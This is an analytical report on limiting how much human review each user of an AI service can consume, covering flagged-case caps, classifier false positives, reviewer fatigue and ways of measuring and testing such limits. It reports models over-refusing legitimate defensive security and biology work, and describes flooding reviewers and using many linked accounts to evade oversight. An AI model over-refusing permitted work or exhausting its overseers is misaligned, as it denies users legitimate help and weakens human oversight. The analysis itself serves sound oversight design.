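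Counting each person once would be fairest to individuals, but the developer would have to know who they are, and it often has only the code that a business customer supplies for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests using a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in, so a visitor who starts a new session could be counted as a new user. OpenAI also tells customers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, which leaves much of the enforcement to the customer.

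Counting organisations avoids most of this, because the developer has a contract with each one and an organisation gains nothing by inventing end users. It also gives each organisation a reason to deal with users who cause problems. But, as with a cap on each organisation's open cases, large platforms get too little review capacity, and one person can use up a platform's whole share. OpenAI's cybersecurity checks restrict an individual end user only after human review and warnings, so identifying the right person also uses review capacity.

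The best compromise is probably to divide capacity at two levels, as suggested for open-case caps. The developer first divides reviewers' time among organisations and individual subscribers, then divides each organisation's share among its end users. Briscoe gives the example of a university that pays for its connection like any other customer but treats its students equally. Each customer could choose how to divide its own share, as administrators using Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* can choose whether to separate traffic by user or by project area.

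Agents should not count as users. Lee and colleagues define a fair share so that an agent and all the sub-agents it starts split one share. If eight processors serve four tasks, each task is entitled to two processors, whether it runs two agents or sixteen. A task with a single agent gets only one, because an agent can't use more than one processor. The same rule for reviewers would stop a customer from gaining review time by splitting a job into more pieces.

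### What should set the weights

Weights are easy to add to the counter. The system divides each charge by the user's weight, so a 12-minute review adds 6 minutes for a user with a weight of two.

Payment is a reasonable weight in dividing reviews of agent actions on hold, where the customer bears most of the harm from delay, but not reviews of suspected misuse. Companies already sell computing power this way, and Lee and colleagues list service tiers that range from dedicated processors to discounted batch jobs. Larger customers may also produce more cases because they do more, and their fees can pay for more reviewers. But a murder threat from a free account is as urgent as one from a paying customer, and the potential victim has no say in which plan the user chose. Charging separately for each review would be a bad idea even for held actions, because customers can't predict when a classifier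 will flag them. Briscoe notes that internet users strongly dislike unpredictable charges.

Account history is more closely related to risk. A user with twenty cleared flags and no violations is probably doing unusual but legitimate work, and a higher weight would get their held tasks reviewed sooner. However, people can buy or steal old accounts, and new users have had no chance to build a record. Weighting by history also brings back the saved credit that the token counter deliberately rules out, so the weight should have a low maximum and fade over time.

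Verified identity makes it harder to split activity among accounts, which is a good reason to give verified users a larger share of review capacity. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a reviewed access programme for security work, limits each approval to a particular person or service, project and model. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program. However, verification requires someone to check applications, and it takes away the privacy of users who may have good reasons to stay anonymous. It also doesn't show that a person's intentions are good, so a verified user's severe flags deserve the same attention as anyone else's.

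Severity of risk should matter more than any of these, but it is a property of the case rather than the user. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), one content-moderation system ranks posts within each queue by predicted views, severity and review time. If severity instead raised a user's weight, one alarming message would speed up the review of all that user's trivial cases, and users who wanted faster review would have a reason to write one.

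A separate queue for severe cases keeps per-user limits from delaying them. Kubernetes lets some requests skip its queues, but its documentation warns that exempting routine health checks would let a hostile party send them in any volume. Similarly, if an AI developer exempted everything that mentioned violence, a user could flood the separate queue. The developer should reserve that queue for cases that a more careful automated check rates as credible, and track how many of these cases each user generates.

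Reviewers who handle the severe queue can help with other queues between cases. Kubernetes lets each priority level lend some of its seats to the others and reclaim them at adjustments every ten seconds. By default, the level for ordinary work can lend 90% of its seats, while the level for machine health updates can lend only 25%. Reviewers can't switch so quickly, because someone halfway through a long conversation would have to finish it or waste the time already spent. A developer could lend these reviewers only for short cases and always keep at least one of them free.

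## What limits cost legitimate users

Limits on flagged cases are only as accurate as the software that flags them. Someone whose ordinary work resembles misuse will fill an open-case cap more often than other users and spend more time waiting for reviewers, without breaking any rule. The evidence for this is strongest for security and biology researchers. Teams that share an account, new users and speakers of some languages may have the same problem, but hardly any published measurements cover them.

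### Two customers under the same cap

Suppose two customers run agents around the clock without breaking any rules, and each has a cap of two open cases. Classifiers mistakenly flag customer A once every 100 hours on average and customer B once every 10 hours. If reviewers closed none of the resulting cases, A would reach the cap after about 200 hours and B after about 20.

Once reviewers start deciding cases, the gap widens. A pause begins only if a second flag arrives while the first case is still open. B has ten times as many first flags, and each is about ten times as likely to have a second flag follow it in time, so B can spend up to a hundred times as long paused. If flags arrive independently and a paused customer produces none, the share of time that a customer spends paused under a cap of two is

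$$P = \frac{a^2/2}{1 + a + a^2/2}$$

where $a$ is the customer's flags per hour of activity multiplied by the average number of hours from flag to decision. This is a case of the *Erlang B formula*, which telephone engineers use for lines that reject callers when busy. (Erlang C is for callers who wait.)

| Average time from flag to decision | A's paused time per 1,000 hours | B's paused time per 1,000 hours |
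|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 45 seconds | 71 minutes |
| 5 hours | 71 minutes | 77 hours |
| 20 hours | 16 hours | 400 hours |

The cap is a minor nuisance even for B when reviewers are quick, but B loses 40% of its working time when they fall behind. B could lose more in practice, because an agent that works on the same suspicious-looking code all day may set off the same classifier repeatedly.

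If decisions take five hours, raising B's cap to four would cut B's paused time from 77 hours to less than two, close to A's. So a legitimate user with a high flag rate doesn't need a cap ten times as large. The higher cap also adds little review work, since reviewers would receive about 100 cases from B in 1,000 hours instead of 92. But a malicious user with the same cap could keep four cases open all the time, so the developer needs some reason to trust a user before raising their cap.

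### Security researchers

People who defend computer systems have to discuss attacks. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for vulnerabilities, which could come from the code's owner or from someone who stole it. The paper proposes that developers weigh a request's risks, its value for defence, and how often legitimate users make it.

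*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 exchanges from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused or gave only vague help with 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% for the rest. It was highest, at 43.8%, for requests about hardening a system (closing off its weaknesses before an attack).

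The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of prompts without such a statement. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statements, the refusal rate for the same prompts fell to 13.7%, so the statements themselves seem to have caused some of the refusals. One possible reason is that attackers often make the same claim.

The paper's most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for prompts that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of permission, but the other reported rates imply that this comes from only about ten prompts. The three models also date from 2024, and a model's refusal is different from a flag that sends a case to a reviewer. The study is good evidence that software can mistake defensive work for an attack, but it doesn't measure how often today's classifiers do so.

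In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that redirect requests on cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects to a less capable model. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. That could mean that every user is redirected in one session out of twenty, or that one user in twenty is redirected in every session.

The complaints suggest that the burden was concentrated. A Ukrainian news report, *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), names two security specialists who found Fable unusable for harmless work. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said that even reading a blog post could trigger a refusal, and Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code could too. These are individual complaints, but Anthropic has confirmed that it expected many false positives.

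Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Later that June, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Programmers were therefore inconvenienced to block a technique that was not especially dangerous. By Anthropic's own account, it had unlocked only routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

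In a later post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block everything in the two most dangerous, including penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. They also blocked a large fraction of the low-risk requests that both attackers and defenders make. Only the fourth category, which includes debugging and analysing logs, was meant to be allowed in full, apart from requests blocked by mistake.

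The next model, Fable 5.1, was less restrictive. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding agent could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though penetration testers still got the weaker model. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifiers became.

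### Biologists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The update mostly helped people who asked about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. A large average improvement can therefore do little for the users most affected by the limits.

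OpenAI has a similar problem. It acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. Neither company has published the share of biologists' requests that it blocks or sends to human review.

### What a fallback costs

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Claude now answers a blocked request with a weaker model from the Opus series, labels the answer and displays a notice. The user can switch back, but may trigger the classifier again if the original request is still in the conversation. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memories, so a user can be blocked because of something someone else wrote.

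Some users pay for harmless requests that a classifier wrongly blocks. If a biology classifier blocks a request before any answer appears, Anthropic still charges for it to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. Anthropic explains the difference by saying that the biology classifier is among those with the fewest false positives.

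A fallback is much milder than a pause and needs no human reviewer. A developer that caps open cases therefore shouldn't count a fallback as an open case unless the developer also sends the conversation to a person. Anthropic adopted a wide safety margin knowing that it would catch harmless requests. With a margin like that, counting every fallback toward the cap would pause security researchers over cases that nobody was going to review.

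### Shared accounts, new accounts and languages

Like the writing app's users, a team behind one account could together fill a shared cap. Suppose a company has 200 employees, classifiers mistakenly flag each of them once every 200 working hours, and each decision takes half an hour. If each employee had a separate cap of two, each would lose less than a second in a 40-hour week. If they shared one cap of two, the company would produce about one flag an hour, and each employee would lose about three hours a week.

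There seem to be no published figures on how often this happens, but developers do have rules that affect a whole organisation at once. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives approved users fewer restrictions on security work. If an organisation on the API exceeds its limit on users in the upper tiers, it loses this special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Administrators count toward the total even if they do no security work.

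New users have no record of harmless activity to offset a suspicious flag. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the model's recorded thinking, a technique people had used to copy the model's abilities. Existing accounts were exempt until later models. The restriction therefore affected honest and dishonest new users alike, but not anyone who had opened fake accounts earlier. This is evidence that new users were treated differently, but not that they had more false positives. No developer appears to publish error rates by account age.

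Developers also don't appear to publish them by language. There are two reasons to expect differences between languages. A classifier that has seen fewer examples of a language may make more mistakes in it, and a company may have few reviewers who can read it, so decisions take longer. These effects multiply. Under a cap of two, if customer A's flag rate doubled and decisions took an hour and a half instead of half an hour, $a$ would be six times as high and A would spend about 35 times as long paused. A developer could test for the first effect by translating harmless prompts into many languages and comparing how often its classifiers flag each version.

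### What Anthropic's bans and appeals show

The best figures on contested restrictions concern bans. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the first half of 2025, and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned |
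|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic received about 3.5 appeals for every 100 banned accounts in both of the last two periods, but the share that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a decision, and the published totals fit either explanation.

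The 10.6% covers only bans that were appealed, and more than 96% of bans were not. If the overturned bans were the only mistakes, the error rate across all bans would be about 0.4%. If one in ten bans was wrong, there would be more than a million wrongful bans. People who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal, which suggests the true rate is well below 10.6%. But some legitimate users will have given up or gone to a competitor instead of appealing, and reviewers may have wrongly rejected some appeals. The periods for bans and appeals also don't match exactly, since someone banned in December may appeal in January.

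Bans are also more severe than caps, which only delay users, but caps would probably affect more legitimate users. The ban figures give an idea of how much work contested restrictions create, but they aren't a basis for predicting how many legitimate users caps would affect.

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals over 181 days, or about 2,200 a day. It doesn't say whether a person reads every appeal. If a person did, and each appeal took an assumed ten minutes, review would take about 366 hours a day. That is the work of about 85 people who each read for thirty hours a week, up from 11 in the previous half-year. Reviewers would spend about 95 minutes on appeals for every ban they reversed, compared with five hours in the previous half-year, which would make appeals a much better use of their time than before.

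A badly designed cap could create the same kind of work. Suppose each pause keeps one 12-minute case out of the queue, and each appeal takes 24 minutes. The cap then saves reviewers time only if fewer than half of the paused users appeal. If they appealed at the same rate as users banned by Anthropic, appeals would use up about 7% of the time saved. But users whose agent stops in the middle of a job may appeal far more often than the owners of banned accounts, many of whom were probably running scams.

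### Verification

Users can easily fake a claim of permission in a prompt, so the developer needs to check it some other way. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers.

| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
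| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Approval loosens the classifiers, so they should raise fewer mistaken flags, though Anthropic warns that approved users will still run into some. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one get the lower one while they wait, which helps because Red Team decisions are taking more than two weeks due to high demand. Verification has its own queue, and a company that used the same staff for applications and flagged cases would shift the staff shortage from one queue to the other without reducing it.

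The conditions favour established organisations. A small testing firm without public credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Red Team applicants also need background checks and company-controlled devices. An independent researcher can get only Defense Access, and users of the free plan can't apply at all. OpenAI's special access for biology favours established organisations even more, because it is limited to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Scientists outside those institutions can't use that programme, even for harmless work.

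Applicants also give up privacy. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical government document with a photo, and may ask for a live selfie. It doesn't accept digital or student IDs, so people who have only those can't pass. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, for example to review an appeal. When Anthropic introduced the checks, TechRadar reported that some users feared the company would keep their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic says it won't use the data to train models, but it may have to disclose it in response to legal demands.

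Verifying one person on behalf of a group reduces this intrusion. For a discounted plan, Anthropic verifies the head of a university or nonprofit laboratory, who can then add the other researchers. A developer could similarly give a laboratory a higher cap, with a separate cap for each member. The laboratory's head would be responsible for the people they add.

### Notice and a guaranteed minimum

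A user who doesn't know why an agent stopped may waste hours looking for a fault in their own software instead of changing the task or asking for help. Developers have sometimes kept limits secret. Anthropic hid limits on what AI researchers could do with Fable 5, then reversed them after a backlash (Fortune, 2026). Its public list of subjects that can trigger a visible fallback now includes frontier model development.

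For an open-case cap, the notice could give the number of undecided cases, the general subject of each and the expected wait. Software can write it, so it would add almost no work for reviewers. But an attacker can try different wordings and learn from each notice what the classifier catches. A general subject such as "cybersecurity" gives away much less than the sentence that caused the flag. The developer should also be able to withhold a notice when it would warn someone under investigation for a credible threat.

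A guaranteed minimum would let paused users keep doing some things, such as having ordinary conversations with a weaker model or running one agent that can't change files. Anthropic's fallback works somewhat like this, since the user still gets some answer. The minimum can't be generous, because a person with several accounts gets it on each one. Ten requests an hour would hardly help a programmer, but would give someone with fifty accounts 500 an hour. It makes more sense to define the minimum by type of activity than by number of requests, and to choose activities that rarely produce flags.

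The developer could also guarantee that no pause lasts longer than a set maximum, such as four hours, unless a case is severe. Legitimate users need this protection most when reviewers are overloaded, but that is also the worst time to weaken the cap. If decisions take 20 hours, a cap of two normally limits a user to one new case every ten hours, but a four-hour maximum would allow one every four hours. I would accept that for users whose earlier flags reviewers have cleared, but not for new accounts.

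### Faster appeals and fewer mistaken flags

An appeal against a pause is useful only if it is decided quickly. OpenAI's target of ten business days may be tolerable for a complaint about a ban, but an agent's job will usually be pointless by then. A separate appeal is usually unnecessary, because the reviewer who decides the open case will end the pause anyway. The user should be able to attach an explanation to that case, such as a contract for a penetration test. Reading it would take the reviewer an extra minute or two, while a separate appeal would require another full review.

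Appeals also reduce users' privacy, because someone has to keep the conversation and read it. Anthropic says it stores all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. Its newer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keep the data on the customer's own systems and, by default, leave any human review to the customer. This gives a hospital or law firm more privacy and the developer's reviewers less work. But a customer may be slow to report its own employees, and a dishonest customer won't report itself.

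Developers can reduce mistaken flags without checking users' identities or having people read more of their conversations. For a customer who seldom reaches a cap of two, paused time is roughly proportional to the square of the flag rate, so 60% fewer mistaken flags would cut paused time by about 84%, and 85% fewer would cut it by about 98%. Better classifiers would do little for virologists, who would still need a way to show who they are, because Anthropic's classifier is working as intended when it blocks virology.

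## How the limits fail and how to detect it

Limits on each user's demand are meant to give reviewers enough time to judge cases well. A company can have short queues and few paused users and still not give them that time, because tired or hurried reviewers also get through cases quickly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems with many agents, but a count of waiting cases won't always reveal this saturation. People can also get round the limits by using several accounts, and ordinary software faults can let users exceed them.

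### Tired reviewers

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a human reviewer who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. Turan labelled 125 actions, many deliberately hard to judge: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as dangerous enough to block. Software gives each action a risk score. Actions that reach a threshold go to the reviewer, and the agent carries out the rest without review.

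The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first $C$ reviews and then gets steadily worse. The chance of catching a dangerous action at review number $\ell$ is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\; \ell - C)\bigr)$$

If $C$ is 25, the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions at the 30th review, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviews before errors begin | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything | Best share to send to the reviewer | Danger that gets through at that share |
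|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 64% | 56% |
| 25 | 57% | 64% | 42% |
| 50 | 39% | 72% | 22% |

In the middle row, when every action goes to the reviewer, about 47 of the 83 that Turan labelled as needing approval or blocking get through. When 64% of actions go to the reviewer, about 35 get through, counting those the reviewer never sees. That 64% is still 80 actions, more than three times the load at which errors begin.

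Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and leaves a study of real reviewers to future work. The result depends entirely on the curve, since a reviewer who never tired would do best by seeing everything. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break, so a company couldn't adopt 25 reviews as a workload. The simulation is a good reason to test whether reviewers' accuracy falls during a shift, but a company can't use it to decide how much to send them.

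Per-user caps don't limit the total number of cases, so they can't prevent reviewer fatigue without a separate limit on each reviewer's cases per shift.

### Hurried reviewers

Reviewers may cut corners without being tired. In the queueing model by Bartolucci and Vivo, reviewers check an item only if its chance of containing an error is above

$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

where $\theta$ is the cost of the delay that extra checking causes, $\kappa$ is how quickly checking removes errors, and $K$ is the cost of a missed error. As the queue grows, $\theta$ rises and more items pass unchecked.

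The items they do check also get less time. For an item whose chance of error is $\pi$, the best checking time is $\ln(\pi/\pi^*)/\kappa$ hours, which reduces the chance of error to the threshold $\pi^*$. In the example where the threshold rises from 11% to 33%, an item with a 60% chance of error gets about 18 minutes of checking instead of 52, and an error is three times as likely to remain. The reviewers are busy 50% of the time before the change and 62% after it, so accuracy can fall long before the team is overloaded.

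This is also theory, and real reviewers don't weigh the downsides of delay so exactly. But if the model is right, a company can make matters worse by judging reviewers on speed, because delay then harms them more personally.

Rushed reviews also weaken an open-case cap. If reviewers decide cases in 15 minutes instead of 30, a user with a cap of two open cases can take up eight reviews an hour instead of four. If the average review fell from 12 minutes to 9, the example team of ten would seem able to finish 67 cases an hour instead of 50, so a manager might raise the caps.

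### One person with several accounts

If each account can have $K$ open cases, a person with $m$ accounts can have $mK$. The twelve users who could take up nearly all of the example team's time might be one person. Someone can also deliberately exhaust reviewers by sending them too much to review, and limits only partly prevent this. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a simulation in which such attempts succeeded 45% to 60% of the time despite limits on approval requests.

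Banning an account doesn't always stop its owner from using the service. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a February letter that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used a second ChatGPT account besides the one OpenAI banned in June 2025. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who come back, but the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports O'Leary's statement that the shooter had somehow evaded that system. O'Leary doesn't say in the letter when the shooter opened the second account or whether it raised any flags, so the case is evidence about bans, not about overloaded reviewers. But it suggests another reason to link accounts, because a reviewer who reads a flagged conversation from an unlinked second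 account can't see the user's history on the first.

Some operators control far more accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of Anthropic's models. They had over 16 million exchanges with the models, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which might not look unusual. In one case, a reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Under a cap of two, 20,000 accounts could have 40,000 open cases, which would take 800 hours for the team of ten to review. These companies wanted the models' answers and had no reason to fill a review queue, but a per-account cap would have done little to stop them if they had tried.

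### What it costs to link accounts

Anthropic connected the accounts through network addresses, technical data attached to requests, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A developer could use such details to make linked accounts share one cap. It would have to compare the details of all users, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and keep some of this data after an account closes to recognise a banned user who returns.

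The signs can also mislead, because families share computers and payment cards. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from a Chinese technology publication, reports that around 2 November OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could use the same device or card. Six days later, many users complained of sudden bans. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), a Chinese press roundup, gathered similar complaints from Reddit and Chinese developer communities. Some users said they had followed the rules but lost their accounts over supposed links to banned ones. OpenAI's support account directed people to the appeal process without explaining the bans. The complaints are unverified, and the connection between the bans and the new device limits is speculation.

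Even an accurate linking system can make more wrong links than correct ones if few people use extra accounts to get round a cap. Suppose 200 of the example's 200,000 users do. A system that finds 80% of them and wrongly links 0.2% of everyone else would make 160 correct links and about 400 wrong ones.

How much this matters depends on what the company does with a link. Two users like customer A from the earlier example would each have one mistaken flag every 100 hours. If they had to share a cap of two, and decisions took half an hour, their paused time would rise from 45 seconds to about three minutes per 1,000 hours. If the company banned every linked account, about 400 people would wrongly lose access. A weak link should therefore lead only to a shared cap, and a person should check the evidence before a ban. Checking all 560 links at 12 minutes each would take the team of ten about eleven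 hours.

Reviewers also need to see how strong a link is. If a case file states as a fact that the user belongs to a banned network, a reviewer may read a harmless conversation as a threat.

### Retries, lost cases and outdated limits

Limits can fail without anyone trying to defeat them. Much software automatically resends failed requests. If the system holds an agent's action for review but returns an ordinary error, the agent's software might retry every 30 seconds. If every attempt opens a case, 60 retries in half an hour turn one doubtful action into 61 cases. A cap of two would stop this at the first retry, but it would also pause the customer's other agents over one action. The system should instead add repeated attempts to the existing case and specify when the software can retry. It should also end pauses at slightly different times so the waiting software doesn't all restart at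 once.

A case can get lost when it moves between queues or when the reviewer handling it goes on leave. Under an open-case cap, a lost case keeps its slot, so two lost cases pause a user permanently. Average waiting times won't reveal this, because companies usually calculate them from decided cases, which don't include lost ones. If a fault loses one case in 1,000, a team that receives 45 an hour loses about one a day. Giving priority to old cases helps when newer ones keep overtaking them, but not when a case is no longer in any queue. The system therefore has to compare its list of occupied slots with the queues regularly.

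Limits also go out of date. If a new classifier raised customer B's flag rate by a quarter, and staff shortages lengthened decisions from half an hour to two hours, B's paused time per 1,000 hours would rise from 71 minutes to about 24 hours, even with the same cap. O'Leary promises in the letter that OpenAI will periodically assess the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence. Changing those thresholds changes the number of flagged cases, so the company should recalculate its caps at the same time.

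OpenAI adjusts its computing limits often. In August 2026 it restored five-hour limits for Plus subscribers to manage computing resources (Gangwar, 2026, *Bad news*). In October it doubled the limits on its more expensive plans after users objected to a planned cut (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). Users complain about limits that are too tight but have little reason to complain about loose ones, so a cap on review demand could loosen over time while the reviewers' workload grows.

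Users are also unlikely to report a counting error in their favour. *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026) describes a billing mistake OpenAI made when it launched GPT-6.2. After OpenAI corrected it, paying users could reach their limits up to 40% faster. If a system undercounted open cases in the same way, the first sign might be a long review queue.

### What to measure

Six measures would catch most of these problems.

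| Measure | What it can reveal | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest open case | A lost case, or one that newer cases keep overtaking | Return lost cases to the queue and raise priority with age |
| Time per review | Haste if it falls, harder cases if it rises | Give each reviewer fewer cases, or recalculate review capacity |
| Share of planted test cases caught | Violations that reviewers miss | Shorten shifts, reduce the load or improve training |
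| Reversal rate, on appeal or second reading | Wrong first decisions | Correct the classifier or the guidance behind the errors |
| Share of review capacity used by the top 1% of users | Whether a few users cause the load | If they do, adjust their caps or fix the classifier that flags them; if not, add reviewers or admit fewer cases overall |
| Legitimate users throttled, and hours lost | The cost of the limits | Raise caps for users whose flags reviewers have cleared |

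Some of these measures are hard to interpret alone. If reviews get shorter but reviewers catch as many test cases as before, the cases may have become easier. If review time and the share of test cases caught both fall, the reviewers are probably rushing. A low reversal rate might mean that first decisions are good, that few users appeal, or that hurried staff reject appeals without reading them. A second reviewer could help distinguish these explanations by rereading a random sample of cases without knowing the first decisions.

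Test cases need a right answer, which can be hard to establish. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, in the role of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. It labeled 45 actions safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one. Agreement among the three roles was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. People might agree more or less, but a company should plant only cases on which several experienced reviewers agree. Reviewers will then probably do better on the test cases than on real ones, which are often less clear. The company also has to make sure that nobody reports a planted threat to the police.

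The company could use planted cases to measure the fatigue curve that Turan assumes. If it planted 200 in the first two hours of shifts and 200 in the last two, and reviewers caught 90% of the early ones and 80% of the late ones, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance alone. At 12 minutes each, the 400 cases would take 80 hours, or about 1% of the monthly hours of ten reviewers working around the clock. The company would learn very little about any one reviewer from these cases, because each reviewer would see only a few dozen.

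The share of capacity used by the top 1% of users is easy to misread because most users have no flagged cases in a given week. At 45 cases an hour, 200,000 users produce 7,560 cases a week. If every user were equally likely to cause a case, the top 1% would still account for about 28% of them, because all 2,000 of those users would have at least one case while most users had none. Over a year, their share would be about 3%. The company should therefore compare the actual share with what chance would produce over the same period. It should also calculate the share both by account and by group of linked accounts. If the second figure is much higher, some people are probably spreading their activity over several accounts.

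A company has to identify the legitimate users it throttles before it can count them. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Pro?* warns subscribers that measures against misuse may temporarily restrict their use, and says OpenAI will restore access if it finds no violation. The number of restored accounts would be a useful start, but it would miss people who waited without complaining or who left. For a cap, the company could count every paused user whose open cases reviewers later cleared. It should report the hours lost by the worst-affected users as well as the average, because the lost time is spread so unevenly.

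### Testing the rule before enforcing it

A developer can test a cap without pausing anyone by having the system record each pause that the rule would have caused.

1. Measure the current situation for several weeks, including a busy period. Bartolucci and Vivo advise organisations to record the average time per case, its spread and the team's load before they adopt AI tools, and a cap requires the same figures. The company should also decide in advance which results would make it change or abandon the rule.
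2. Turn on the rule in the log only. For each pause, record the user, the open cases, and when the pause would have started and ended.
3. Have reviewers decide cases as usual, without telling them which users the rule would have paused. Their decisions show how many of those users were legitimate.
4. Enforce the rule for a small random group, with severe cases still going straight to reviewers.
5. Extend it in stages and keep the log running.

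When reviewers are slow, the log overstates how much time users would spend paused under a cap, because users who would have been paused keep working and raise more flags. If decisions take 20 hours, customer B would have at least two open cases 59% of the time in the log, but would be paused only 40% of the time under an enforced cap. If decisions take half an hour, the two figures are nearly the same. A company with a slow queue can correct for this by replaying the log and removing flags from activity that a pause would have prevented.

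The small live trial is meant to test how people and their software react. Only a real pause can show how many users appeal, whose programs keep resending requests, and who opens another account. The trial gives a poor estimate of how many legitimate users the rule affects, because it includes too few of them. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the log for all 200,000 users would contain about 200 of them, but a trial on 5% of users would contain about ten, and by chance the count could easily be 5 or 16. The company should assign whole organisations to the trial rather than individual end users, because colleagues may share a cap.

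It is harder to measure whether the rule helps reviewers. Everyone's cases go into the same queue, so if pausing some users shortens it, the users outside the trial benefit too, and comparing the two groups would miss the improvement. The company could instead enforce the rule for everyone in randomly chosen weeks, then compare waiting times and the share of test cases caught between those weeks and the rest. It should let the backlog settle for a day or so after each change before measuring, and should stop the trial if severe cases start to wait longer.

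Logging remains useful after launch. When the company changes a classifier or loses reviewers, it can keep enforcing the old cap while logging what a new cap would do.

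## Results where other institutions limit submissions per person

No AI developer appears to have published results from limiting how much review one user can use. But research funders, conferences and paper archives have limited how much one person may submit to their reviewers, and several did so in 2025 and 2026 because AI had made applications and papers much easier to write. Most of these limits affect few people and reduce reviewers' workload only slightly. Stricter limits could reduce it more, but would also shut out some good submissions.

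### Six grant applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) accepts at most six grant applications a year from any one principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. When it announced the rule, NIH (2025) said that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 applications in a single round, which could unfairly strain its review process. The limit took effect with applications due on 25 September 2025. It covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants.

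NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reports that only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. If those applicants sent ten each and everyone else averaged 1.5, a limit of six per person would have removed about 3% of all applications.

Applications reached a record after the limit took effect. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports 33,640 for the May 2026 round and more than 35,000 for January 2027, even before small businesses had applied. To cope, review committees now discuss 30–35% of applications in most meetings instead of about half, though each application still gets written critiques from three reviewers. There may have been even more applications without the limit, and a lapse in government funding in 2025 had already disrupted the schedule. But a 3% reduction would be smaller than the rise between those two rounds, and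 NIH doesn't appear to have published its own estimate of the limit's effect.

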